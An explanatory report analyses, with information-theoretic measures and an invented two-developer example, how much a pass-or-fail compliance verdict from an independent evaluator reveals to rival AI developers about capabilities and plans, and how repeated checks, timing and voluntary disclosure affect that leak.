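# How much a compliance verdict reveals about an AI developer's capabilities and plans

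## What is a compliance verdict, and what do AI developers want to keep secret?

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems have begun to discuss agreements to restrain one another, for instance by limiting how capable a model may become before safety work catches up. As in arms control, each competitor wants proof that the others are keeping their promises but doesn't want to open its own files to them. One remedy is an intermediary that sees each party's confidential evidence and tells the others only whether that party kept its commitment. This report is a compliance verdict, and in its simplest form it is either pass or fail.

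A competitor who reads even this short message may learn something about how good the other company's models are or what that company plans to do next. How much a competitor can learn, and whether the agreement can work despite that, depends a good deal on how the parties design the verdict.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked every leading AI company to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access so that they could verify whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Under his proposal, companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though he conceded that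 some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

### From promise to reaction

The arrangement begins with a commitment that an outsider can check. A developer might promise to keep a monitoring system switched on, or to keep some measured quantity within an agreed limit. The developer then gives the intermediary private evidence, such as training logs, access to unreleased models and conversations with staff. The intermediary compares this evidence with the commitment, within an agreed scope that fixes which models, activities and commitments the check covers. It reports the verdict to the rivals, the competitors who are also parties to the agreement. A pass gives the rivals a reason to continue keeping their own promises, while after a fail they may protest, demand a remedy or drop the restraint themselves.

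The last step is the reason for having a verdict, but it can also reveal what a developer wants to keep secret. A report that didn't change the rivals' beliefs would give them no assurance, so the parties can only ask for a verdict from which rivals learn little beyond what they need. They have some choice over the form of the report. A binary report is either pass or fail, while a graded report has more levels or gives a score. A delayed report reaches the rivals some time after the conduct it describes.

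Much of this process has already been tried. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about their capabilities, their use and monitoring inside the company, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public facts could be published. METR then published an industry-wide report, which the companies had no right to veto. This was not a compliance verdict, because METR judged risk and did not rule on whether anyone had kept a promise, but it was a public judgment that an outside body based on private evidence.

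In that pilot, any company could leave silently at any point before it approved disclosures, and METR tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies. METR says it allowed silent exits because it needed good working relationships, and they also kept outsiders from inferring anything from a departure. A verdict on a shared limit hides less, because if one developer passes and another fails, any reader can rank the two.

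### Escape and inference

Information can reach a developer's rivals in two ways, and safeguards against one do not prevent the other. The first is a leak of evidence from the intermediary. An inspector might take a training method to their next job, an intruder might copy the files, or a published report might include a number that its writers should have left out. These are all failures, and they have ordinary remedies such as vetting, confidentiality contracts and redaction.

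A rival can learn something by inference even if the intermediary is honest and its security is perfect, because the verdict is true and the rival can reason from it. Suppose a developer has promised not to train any model above a certain size, and passes. Its rivals now know that it has no such model, and they can plan accordingly. This report uses "leak" only for this route, to mean what a rival learns about a developer's capabilities or plans from a verdict, beyond the fact of compliance.

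Checking compliance sometimes means measuring capability. If a developer has promised to keep a model's score above or below a limit, a pass reveals which side of the limit the score is on, however briefly the intermediary words the verdict. A rival learns almost nothing about how capable a model is from a pass on a promise to keep a monitor running on it.

### What developers guard

AI developers probably most want to keep their training progress secret. According to the Hindustan Times, leading developers typically treat measurements from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data, as closely guarded trade secrets. Methods come next, because a competitor who learns how a company got its result can avoid repeating the research. Release dates matter because a rival who knows that a strong model is finished can time its own launch accordingly.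 Compute plans, meaning how much computing hardware a company will have and when, reveal future models early, because a company must build a large computer before pretraining a model on it.

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern that findings could reveal trade secrets. The companies also worried that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. Precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at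 the same time.

Both companies disputed parts of this picture. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, that it routinely redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One source thought that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had already progressed by 8 October, so the anonymous accounts may overstate how firm the demands were. The concern hardly depends on those accounts, because Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and METR (2026) had attached a notice to its June evaluation of OpenAI's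 GPT-5.6 Sol stating that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the post.

Another source in the Reuters report, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said that what a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. This is the most important difficulty for verdicts, because where the two overlap, removing the secret also removes the finding.

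The publication terms agreed so far vary a good deal. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, ran a pilot review inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA, OpenAI received the full 61-page internal report, while the two nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose those redactions, although they said they expected more transparency in future.

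On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the most detailed on publication. According to the announcement, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It may not publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently; if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI describes this rule as a process for getting company statements about things assessors have picked up informally. OpenAI can also withhold material from assessors,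 and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) lists the grounds as "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.

Nearly all of these rules govern which documents, numbers and remarks may be disclosed, and they barely address what outsiders can infer from what is disclosed. Under Apollo's terms, readers will at least know where something is missing. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion while the conclusion is still published, and a compliance verdict is only a conclusion. The ban on Transluce's results is the exception because it withholds the finding along with the evidence, but the parties to an agreement on restraint could not copy it, because a verdict cannot reassure rivals who never see it. The rule against disclosing redactions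 in the summer pilot may also have limited what outsiders could infer, since a marked gap shows them where to look, though nobody involved has given that as the reason.

None of the four November assessments is strictly a compliance check. Mowshowitz objects that none tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. Sharing verdicts between rivals is still a proposal, though competitors can already read the announced scope of an assessment.

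### A number to promise about

To hold each other to a limit, rivals need a quantity to measure. OpenAI proposed one on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The post argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text or code that it did not see in training. A model that narrows the next token down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which a model would have if it always predicted the right token with certainty.

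Developers usually work with the logarithm. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Lower values are better. With natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning, ten equally likely candidates give about 2.30 and two give about 0.69. The measure describes the base model, which is the model after pretraining but before the developer trains it further to follow instructions or reason at length.

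On held-out code from its internal codebase, OpenAI puts GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. It links values below 0.8 on the same code with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. According to the Free Press Journal's account of the post, OpenAI's systems began to answer long-standing open problems in mathematics after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know which.

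Pachocki then proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until the tools for understanding and monitoring AI systems had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors of a model's written reasoning. He admits that being the first to publish the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he considers the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Within days, commentators began drawing conclusions about OpenAI's pretraining from the curve.

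The measure has well-known faults, several of which the post itself acknowledges. Developers train on different data and test on different datasets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that models which cut text into tokens differently will get different scores, and complains that a measure of pretraining alone misses at least half the picture. For example, it does not capture the improvement from letting a model reason step by step. A common test set might make scores easier to compare. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same dataset as OpenAI's models, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a warning from Microsoft's AI chief that different developers' scores are not directly comparable.

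One fault of perplexity as a measure is that nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach on real data, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. Pachocki points out that near that floor, smaller gains in perplexity may correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. A competitor might then care a great deal about a difference of a hundredth or two, which makes even small differences worth hiding.

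### Developers A and B

We can put numbers on the leak with an invented case in which developer A has promised its rival B not to train a base model with a log-perplexity below 0.70. No such promise exists. Pachocki set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS notes, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) stresses that the proposal comes from one company, with no sign in the post that any other developer has agreed to it. The figure of 0.70 is the upper edge of the window in which Pachocki expects new abilities.

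B's beliefs are invented too. Before any verdict arrives, B thinks A's best base model, released or not, is equally likely to be at any of the twelve values from 0.66 to 0.77, in steps of 0.01. A keeps its promise at the eight values from 0.70 up and breaks it at the four from 0.66 to 0.69. Equal probabilities keep the arithmetic simple, but a real competitor would have gathered hints from A's products and job advertisements and would think some values more likely than others.

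The case also assumes that both companies have accepted one held-out test set, that A hides no model, and that the intermediary makes no mistakes. The intermediary runs A's base models on the test set, compares the lowest result with 0.70, and sends B a single word.

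## How can the leak from a single pass or fail be measured?

A login page has to reject wrong passwords, and every rejection tells an attacker one thing that the password is not. Nobody can remove this leak without making the page useless, so computer scientists have tried to measure it. Their field, quantitative information flow, describes an observer by a list of probabilities, one for each value that a secret might have. The observer sees an output, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and ends up less uncertain on average. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, sums up the accounting in one line:

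initial uncertainty = information leaked + remaining uncertainty.

In our example, the secret is the log-perplexity of A's best base model, the output is the verdict, and the observer is B. Because the promise limits that same number, everything B learns about it counts here as leak, even what A agreed to disclose. Smith's measures can't separate agreed disclosures from unwanted ones, and he lists this as a problem for future work.

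### Counting possibilities

The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. If X is the secret and p(x) is the probability that the observer gives to the value x, then

H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)),

where Σ means a sum over all the possible values. The unit is the bit. Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions that an observer would have to ask to find the secret, an interpretation that *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) takes from Cachin. When all the values are equally likely, the formula reduces to the logarithm of their number. B starts with twelve, so its uncertainty is log₂ 12, or 3.585 bits.

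A pass rules out the four values below 0.70 and leaves eight, so B's uncertainty falls to log₂ 8 = 3 bits and the pass has given it 0.585 bits. A fail leaves only four values, or 2 bits of uncertainty, and so gives B 1.585 bits. B expects a pass two times in three, which makes the average leak

(2/3 × 0.585) + (1/3 × 1.585) = 0.918 bits.

This average is the Shannon leakage, also called mutual information. With Y for the verdict, it is the entropy before the verdict minus the average entropy after it:

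I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) · H(X|Y = y).

Mutual information is symmetric, so we can also calculate it as H(Y) − H(Y|X), B's uncertainty about the verdict minus the uncertainty that would remain if B knew the secret. In the example none would remain, because the log-perplexity determines the verdict. The leak therefore equals H(Y), which depends only on the probability B assigns to a pass before hearing the verdict.

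### The chance of a correct guess

Smith objects that an average of this kind can hide a serious threat. He compares two programs that handle a long secret number, here taken to be 80 bits. The first prints the whole number if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last 11 bits. By Shannon's measure, the second leaks slightly more, 11 bits against about 10.2. But the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the second always leaves an attacker 69 bits to guess.

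Mutual information comes from the theory of communication, where a sender uses the same channel many times. As *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains, it fits less well when an adversary sees only one output or a few. Smith's alternative starts from the observer's chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try, which he calls its vulnerability:

V(X) = the largest p(x), and V(X|Y) = Σ p(y) · (the largest p(x|y)).

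The min-entropy leakage is the factor by which the output raises this chance, converted to bits:

log₂( V(X|Y) / V(X) ).

On this measure the first program leaks about 77 bits and the second still leaks 11.

Before the verdict, B's chance of guessing A's exact log-perplexity is 1/12. It rises to 1/8 after a pass and 1/4 after a fail, which average to 1/6 when weighted by the probability of each verdict. The verdict therefore doubles B's chance on average, so the min-entropy leakage is exactly one bit, close to the Shannon figure of 0.918 bits.

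### Why n possible reports leak at most log₂ n bits

If the intermediary can send any one of n different reports, both measures have a ceiling of log₂ n. The Shannon leakage is H(Y) − H(Y|X). The second term is never negative, so the leak can't exceed H(Y), the uncertainty about the report. H(Y) is at most log₂ n, which it reaches when all n reports are equally likely. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) uses the same fact to find the most that a program can leak.

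The same limit holds when the leak is measured by how much it improves the observer's chance of guessing correctly. Each possible report y contributes p(y) · (the largest p(x|y)) to that chance. By Bayes' rule, this equals the largest value of p(x) · p(y|x), which can't exceed the largest p(x), the observer's chance before seeing the report. With n possible reports, the total is at most n times the original chance, so the leak is at most log₂ n bits.

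A binary report can therefore leak at most one bit. By Shannon's measure, it leaks a full bit only if the rival thinks a pass and a fail equally likely. The number n has to include every outcome the rival can tell apart, so if the intermediary may also decline to rule, n is three and the maximum rises to 1.585 bits. Repeated verdicts and their dates raise it further, as the next section explains.

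The ceiling applies to the average leak over all possible reports. A single report can reveal more, as the fail in our example did.

### A rival who already expects a pass

B would normally have some evidence of its own. Suppose hints from A's products have made B 95% sure of a pass. The average leak falls to 0.286 bits, because B will usually hear what it expected. A pass gives B only 0.074 bits, but a fail gives it 4.32 bits.

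These two figures come from the formula log₂(1/p(y)), which measures how surprising a verdict is. In the original example, a verdict's surprise equalled the drop in B's uncertainty because B thought all twelve values equally likely. The two can differ when B thinks some values are more likely than others. If B spreads its 95% evenly over the eight passing values and the other 5% evenly over the four failing ones, it starts with 3.24 bits of uncertainty, and a fail leaves it with 2. The fail lowers B's uncertainty by 1.24 bits, but its surprise is 4.32 bits. Averaged over both verdicts, the two measures give the same result, 0.286 bits.

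Surprise is the better measure of what one particular verdict reveals, because subtracting the observer's entropy after the verdict from the entropy before it can give an absurd answer. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, review a case in which an observer thinks one value of a secret has a probability of 7/8 and two others 1/16 each. The output then rules out the likeliest value. The observer's entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1, which makes the leak minus 0.33 bits, even though the observer has learned something definite. The same could happen to B. If it had put its whole 95% on the value 0.75, a fail would raise its uncertainty about A's position from 0.39 bits to 2, even though B would be much better informed.

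*Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, avoids this problem by measuring how accurate an observer's beliefs are instead of how certain the observer is. After a fail, B assigns the true value twenty times the probability it did before, so the leak is log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits.

| B's probability of a pass | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average leak in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
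| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 67% | 0.585 | 1.585 | 0.918 |
| 95% | 0.074 | 4.32 | 0.286 |
| 100% | 0 | cannot occur | 0 |

Companies negotiating an agreement can use the average column, since they choose the form of the report before anyone knows the results. A developer about to undergo a check often knows which verdict is coming, so the leak from that particular verdict matters more to it. If A's best model stands at 0.68, for example, a low average leak does not reassure A.

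### When a verdict leaks nothing

The last row of the table shows one case where the leak is zero, because the rival was already certain of the verdict. The verdict then gives that rival no new assurance either.

The leak is also zero if the verdict does not depend on the secret, a condition that computer scientists call noninterference. A promise to keep a monitor running meets this condition if A is equally likely to honor the promise whatever the log-perplexity of its best model. B's twelve values then remain equally likely whether the verdict is a pass or a fail.

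This second case may not hold, because B may know of a connection that A has overlooked. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues recall an example by Dwork. Someone who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can learn his height from a database about Lithuanian women. Similarly, if B knows that A's monitors tend to break down when A brings a much larger model into use, a fail on the monitoring promise is a hint about capability. Alvim and colleagues also prove that, whatever connections the observer knows of, such an indirect leak can't exceed the most that the report could leak about the thing it describes, which for a binary report is still one bit.

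### Restraint or inability

An observer who sees a pass learns that A has no model below 0.70, but not why. Smith points out that a fixed rule for producing outputs sorts secrets into groups, and that an observer can't tell apart two secrets in the same group. A developer that could have reached 0.66 but chose to stop at 0.72 is in the same group as one that could do no better than 0.72, because both pass.

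B can still judge which of the two it is facing, depending on how far it trusts A. So far the twelve values have described the best model A has, but now they will describe the best model A could train if it wanted to, again all equally likely. A can cross the limit in four of the twelve cases, so before the verdict B thinks there is a one-in-three chance that A can.

- If B is sure that A would break its promise whenever it could, a pass proves that A is unable to cross the limit. The leak about A's ability is the familiar 0.918 bits.
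- If B thinks an able A would break its promise half the time, a pass lowers the chance that A is able from 1/3 to 1/5. The average leak is 0.317 bits.
- If B is sure that A keeps its promises, a pass was certain anyway. The chance that A is able stays at 1/3 and the leak is zero.

The rival who trusts A least therefore learns the most about A's ability when A passes. A developer known for keeping its word reveals less by passing, because its rivals can attribute the result to restraint.

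B might also expect developers to train right up to any limit they have accepted, because a stronger model is worth more. A company that could go further would then stop exactly at 0.70, and all five abilities from 0.66 to 0.70 would lead to the same model. After a pass, B would think there is a 5/12 chance, about 42%, that A's best model stands at 0.70, compared with 1/8 under its original beliefs. If B never doubted that A would comply, the pass adds nothing, because B could have worked this out from the promise alone.

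Such an expectation can also mislead. A developer may leave a margin so that a training run that turns out better than planned doesn't put it in breach. If A stopped at 0.74 for this reason, B gives the true value a probability of only 1/12 after a pass, less than the 1/8 it would have given without the expectation.

### What is one bit worth?

Leaking one bit can matter even though a developer's training logs and model weights take up an enormous number of bits. The number of bits leaked measures how far the set of possibilities has shrunk, not how much the difference between those possibilities matters to someone making a decision.

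A gain function supplies what is missing. It assigns a number g(w, x) to every action w that the observer might take and every value x that the secret might have. Before the report, the observer's best choice is worth

V_g(X) = the largest value, over all actions w, of Σ p(x) · g(w, x).

After the report, the observer can choose a different action for each verdict, and V_g(X|Y) is the average value of those choices. Guessing the secret exactly in one try is the special case where a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Suppose instead that B only needs to guess the secret to within a hundredth. B's chance of success is 25% before the verdict, 37.5% after a pass and 75% after a fail.

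The gain can also be measured in money. Suppose, with invented figures, that B has a finished model and must decide whether to launch it now. If A has nothing below 0.70, the launch earns B $300 million. If A does have such a model, A can respond immediately with a better one, and B loses $900 million. Waiting earns nothing. Without a verdict, a launch is worth (2/3 × 300) − (1/3 × 900) = −$100 million on average, so B waits. With a verdict, B launches after a pass and waits after a fail, which earns it 2/3 × 300 = $200 million on average. The verdict's 0.918 bits are therefore worth $200 million to B, and they change its decision when A has kept its promise.

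A report could instead reveal only whether the last digit of A's log-perplexity is even or odd. This would divide the twelve values into two groups of six, so it would leak a full bit, more than the verdict does. But each group contains two values below 0.70, so a launch would still lose $100 million on average whichever answer B heard. B would wait in either case, so the report would be worth nothing to B.

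The objection still has some merit. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) presents the "Miracle" theorem, which states that no gain function without negative values can make the leak larger than the ceiling for guessing. A pass or fail can therefore at most double a rival's expected gain, whatever the rival wants. Doubling would matter little to a rival with a minute chance of success, but it could matter a great deal to one with a large sum at stake.

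To apply the theorem to the launch, we can give B $900 million in starting cash so that none of its outcomes is negative. The verdict then raises B's expected position from $900 million to $1,100 million, a ratio of 1.22, or only 0.29 bits. The difference is still $200 million. Alvim and colleagues recommend the difference over the ratio when the gain is economic, because an attacker deciding whether an attack is worthwhile will compare its cost with the difference.

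The verdict's value depends on B's beliefs as well as its options. If B is already 95% sure of a pass, it will launch without waiting for the verdict and expect to earn $240 million. Knowing the verdict first raises its expected earnings to $285 million, so the verdict is worth $45 million. All of that value comes from the rare case in which a fail stops a disastrous launch.

A report can likewise be useful even when one measure puts its leakage at zero. Alvim and colleagues discuss an imperfect test for a cancer that affects one person in 125. "No cancer" remains the best guess even after a positive result, so the test's min-entropy leakage is zero. Under a gain function that gives much more weight to finding the rare case, the same test leaks 0.87 bits. Similarly, a verdict may give a rival with only a few percent of doubt about a developer enough reason to take some precautions, even if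 it doesn't change the rival's best guess.

To estimate what its own leak would cost, a developer therefore has to know what its rivals could do with the information. In *Posterior vulnerability and leakage* (2020), Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues note that the right gain function depends on the adversary and on what the owner of the secret cares about. Rivals seldom publish their launch plans or budgets, and both can change after the verdict, so A can only estimate the cost in dollars. It can calculate the maximum leak in bits from the form of the report alone.

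## What do repeated checks and their dates reveal?

A single pass-or-fail verdict can reveal at most one bit of information on average, but rivals who agree on a limit will want to check it more than once. Each new verdict narrows the possibilities that earlier ones left open. If verdicts follow events inside a company, the verdicts' dates also show when those events happened.

### Three answers about one model

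Suppose A and B add two warning lines to their agreement, at 0.74 and 0.72, so that neither can approach the limit of 0.70 unnoticed. The intermediary now tells B whether A's best model is below each of the three values. If that model stands at 0.73, B can reason as follows:

- A passes at 0.70, so eight values remain, from 0.70 to 0.77.
- A is below the warning line at 0.74, so four values remain, from 0.70 to 0.73.
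- A is not below the warning line at 0.72, so only 0.72 and 0.73 remain.

B started with twelve possible values for A's log-perplexity and has two left, so it has gained log₂(12/2) ≈ 2.585 bits from three yes-or-no answers. Its chance of guessing the exact value has risen from 1/12 to 1/2, although the intermediary never gave it a score.

The most efficient version of this procedure is binary search. B would ask whether the secret value is above or below the middle of the remaining range, discard the wrong half and repeat. B would start by asking about 0.72, which splits the twelve values into six and six, and would need at most four answers to find the right one. If the test measured log-perplexity to a thousandth instead of a hundredth, B would have 120 values to search but would need only seven answers.

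Binary search requires choosing each question after hearing the last answer. A and B fixed their lines in advance, so some answers repeat what B already knows. For example, if A is not below 0.74, it can't be below 0.72 or 0.70 either. Three fixed lines can produce only four sets of answers, and they leak 1.918 bits on average, whereas three questions chosen by binary search leak 2.918. An agreement could become something like a binary search if it let a rival request a check at any value, or if the parties moved the limit after each verdict. They can prevent this by fixing every line before the first check.

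### Asking the same question again

Most agreements would repeat the same check at the same limit. If A has trained nothing new since the last check, B learns nothing from a second verdict at 0.70. Even if A keeps training, successive verdicts provide largely the same information, because A's best model to date can never get worse. Once A fails a check, it will therefore fail every later one.

Twelve monthly verdicts can therefore form only thirteen histories. Either A never fails, or it first fails in one of the twelve months. The year's verdicts leak at most log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits, while twelve independent yes-or-no answers could form 4,096 histories and leak 12 bits.

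The actual leak is usually smaller still, because B can predict most of the verdicts. Suppose that after each pass, B thinks there is a 10% chance that A will cross the limit before the next check. The next verdict then leaks 0.469 bits on average. If it is another pass, B learns only 0.152 bits, compared with 0.585 bits from the first pass.

This saving depends on what A has promised. A monitor may run in January, fail in February and run again in March, so verdicts on a monitoring promise can form any pattern. The same is true if each check covers only the models trained since the previous check, because each verdict is then about different models. In both cases a year of monthly checks could leak up to 12 bits, though most of the bits from the monitoring promise would be about A's conduct rather than its capabilities.

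Unlike the owner of a password, A also benefits from old answers going out of date. If B narrowed A down to 0.72 or 0.73 in June, it knows less about where A stands by December, when A may have finished another model. Some of what a new verdict reveals only replaces outdated information.

Differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics about a group without exposing any one member, has a general rule for adding up losses of this kind. The publisher adds enough random noise that including or omitting one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Under the basic composition rule, k reports with a loss of ε each have a combined loss of at most kε. Twelve reports with ε = 0.1 can therefore have a combined loss of up to 1.2, which raises the maximum factor from 1.11 to 3.32.

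A truthful verdict has no finite ε, because a pass is certain at 0.70 and impossible at 0.69, so the rule can't quantify A's loss. The parties can still borrow the practice of setting one budget for a whole series of reports instead of judging each report alone.

Early research on differential privacy assumed that a trusted curator held a data set that never changed. Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010) point out in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* that nobody in that setting has a reason to compute the same statistic twice, but many real applications repeat computations. An intermediary who checks developers for years is in the same position as a curator whose data keep changing.

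*Private and Continual Release of Statistics* (Chan, Shi and Song, 2010) shows that a publisher needs much less noise to hide each entry if it plans for repeated releases. The paper's counter receives a stream of zeros and ones and publishes, at every step, roughly how many ones have arrived so far. In a stream of 1,024 steps, the first entry affects all 1,024 published counts, so hiding it separately in each count would take a great deal of noise. The counter instead keeps noisy subtotals for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps, and adds at most ten of them to produce any count. Each entry affects only eleven subtotals. With this method, the error grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of steps.

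An intermediary could not use this design unchanged. The counter hides one entry among many, but A's log-perplexity is a single number, with no other entries to hide it. A small error does little harm in a running count, but it could turn a pass into a fail if A's log-perplexity is close to 0.70.

### What a date adds

Suppose the intermediary reports that A crossed the warning line at 0.74 in March and the one at 0.72 in June. A took three months to improve by 0.02, so B can project that A will reach 0.70 in September. Although A has passed every check at the limit so far, the dates reveal something about its plans as well as its capabilities, because B can now estimate when A must either stop training stronger models or break its promise.

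B's projection is only as good as those dates. If the checks are quarterly, B knows only that A crossed 0.74 between the December and March checks, and 0.72 between the March and June checks. By the same straight-line reasoning, A could then reach 0.70 any time from just after the June check to December.

Progress may not be linear either, because new base models arrive all at once when training runs end, and a company's pace can change. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If A doubled its pace after June, it would reach 0.70 in about six weeks.

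When events trigger the checks, B learns the exact dates of those events. An agreement might require a check whenever a developer finishes a training run, or before its staff start using a new model internally. This catches a violation before anyone builds on the forbidden model. But B also learns from each verdict that a run has ended or that A has a model ready for use, and can count a year's verdicts to find how many such events there were. If B thought A's next run was equally likely to end in any of 52 weeks, a verdict dated to the week gives B log₂ 52 = 5.70 bits about A's schedule. B gains this information even if it was sure A would pass, and even if the check concerned only a monitoring promise.

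On a fixed calendar, B knows the date of every verdict in advance and learns nothing from it.

Cryptographers have faced the same problem. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that an attacker can recover a secret key by measuring how long a computer takes to use it. In one common method, the computer works through the key one binary digit at a time and does an extra multiplication whenever the digit is 1. The running time therefore depends on the key, even if the result reveals nothing about it. By timing many calculations, the attacker can test guesses about one digit after another.

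One defence against timing attacks is to make every calculation take the same time, but this slows them all to the speed of the slowest. Checking compliance on fixed dates is a similar defence, because the timing of a verdict then doesn't depend on what the developer is doing. It also causes delay, since a violation just after a quarterly check can stay hidden for almost three months.

Fixed check dates have another weakness when the conduct leaves no record, because A could switch its monitor off after one check and on again before the next. Random dates would remove that opportunity, and they reveal nothing about A as long as the draw doesn't depend on what A is doing. However, B may wait longer to learn of a violation. If every day has the same chance of a check and there are four checks a year on average, the average wait after a violation is three months, twice as long as with fixed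 quarterly dates.

| When the intermediary checks and reports | What the date reveals | How long a violation can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of each training run | A run has ended | Only as long as the check takes |
| Before each internal deployment | A model is ready for use | As long as the model sits unused |
| On a fixed date every quarter | Nothing | Almost three months |
| On random dates, four a year on average | Nothing | No fixed maximum |

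The intermediary can also check and report at different times. It can examine each model as soon as training ends, then send B one verdict per quarter that covers all of them. B still learns of a violation late, but the intermediary knows at once and can demand a remedy. Inspectors who visit after every run might reveal the training schedule. Evaluators with continuing access, as Amodei proposed in September, would not, because they are always there.

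### When no verdict comes

A calendar hides A's schedule only if a verdict arrives on every date, including quarters in which A trained nothing. Letting A decide whether to publish each verdict may add very little protection, for a reason that two economists explained in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. They considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it, but can't lie about it. A buyer who hears nothing from such a seller will suspect that the quality is low.

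Before any verdict, B thinks there is a two-thirds chance that A has kept its promise. If A has kept it, publishing the pass makes B certain, so A publishes. Only a developer in breach gains by keeping quiet, so B treats silence as a fail. B therefore learns exactly what it would have learned from a compulsory verdict.

The same reasoning leads to a stronger conclusion when scores are certified. Suppose A may publish either its exact log-perplexity or nothing, and B reacts more favourably to higher values.

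1. If B took silence to mean an average developer, it would assume 0.715. An A at 0.72 or above does better by publishing.
2. Silence now points to a value from 0.66 to 0.71, with an average of 0.685. An A at 0.69, 0.70 or 0.71 publishes too.
3. The three values left average 0.67, so an A at 0.68 publishes, and after that an A at 0.67.

Only an A at 0.66 gains nothing by publishing, so its silence reveals its exact position. Economists call this process unravelling. Here it reveals all 3.585 bits, although nobody forced A to publish.

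Unravelling needs several conditions, and an agreement between AI developers might not meet them all. One condition is that a developer loses little by publishing. A developer that has kept its promise may still stay silent because it prefers some suspicion to showing its rivals that it has nothing below 0.70. Silence may then come from an honest developer that is behind as well as from one that has cheated.

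B must also believe that A had a verdict to publish. If the intermediary fails to finish 30% of its checks, for reasons unrelated to the result, A's silence raises B's estimate of a violation from 33% to 62.5%, well short of certainty. The silent exits in METR's pilot relied on a similar doubt, since outsiders could not tell a company that had left from one that had never joined. Parties to an agreement know who else belongs to it, so they could not hide an exit this way. If a contract or law forbids A to publish, B learns nothing from its silence.

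Preserving these doubts would also deprive B of assurance. A more direct remedy is to make reports compulsory and fix their dates. The intermediary then publishes whether or not A wants it to, so A's silence no longer counts as evidence. The agreement also has to provide for checks that the intermediary can't finish, but a developer who expects a fail then has a reason to stall. The agreement could treat obstruction by A as a fail and reserve "no verdict" for delays that A did not cause.

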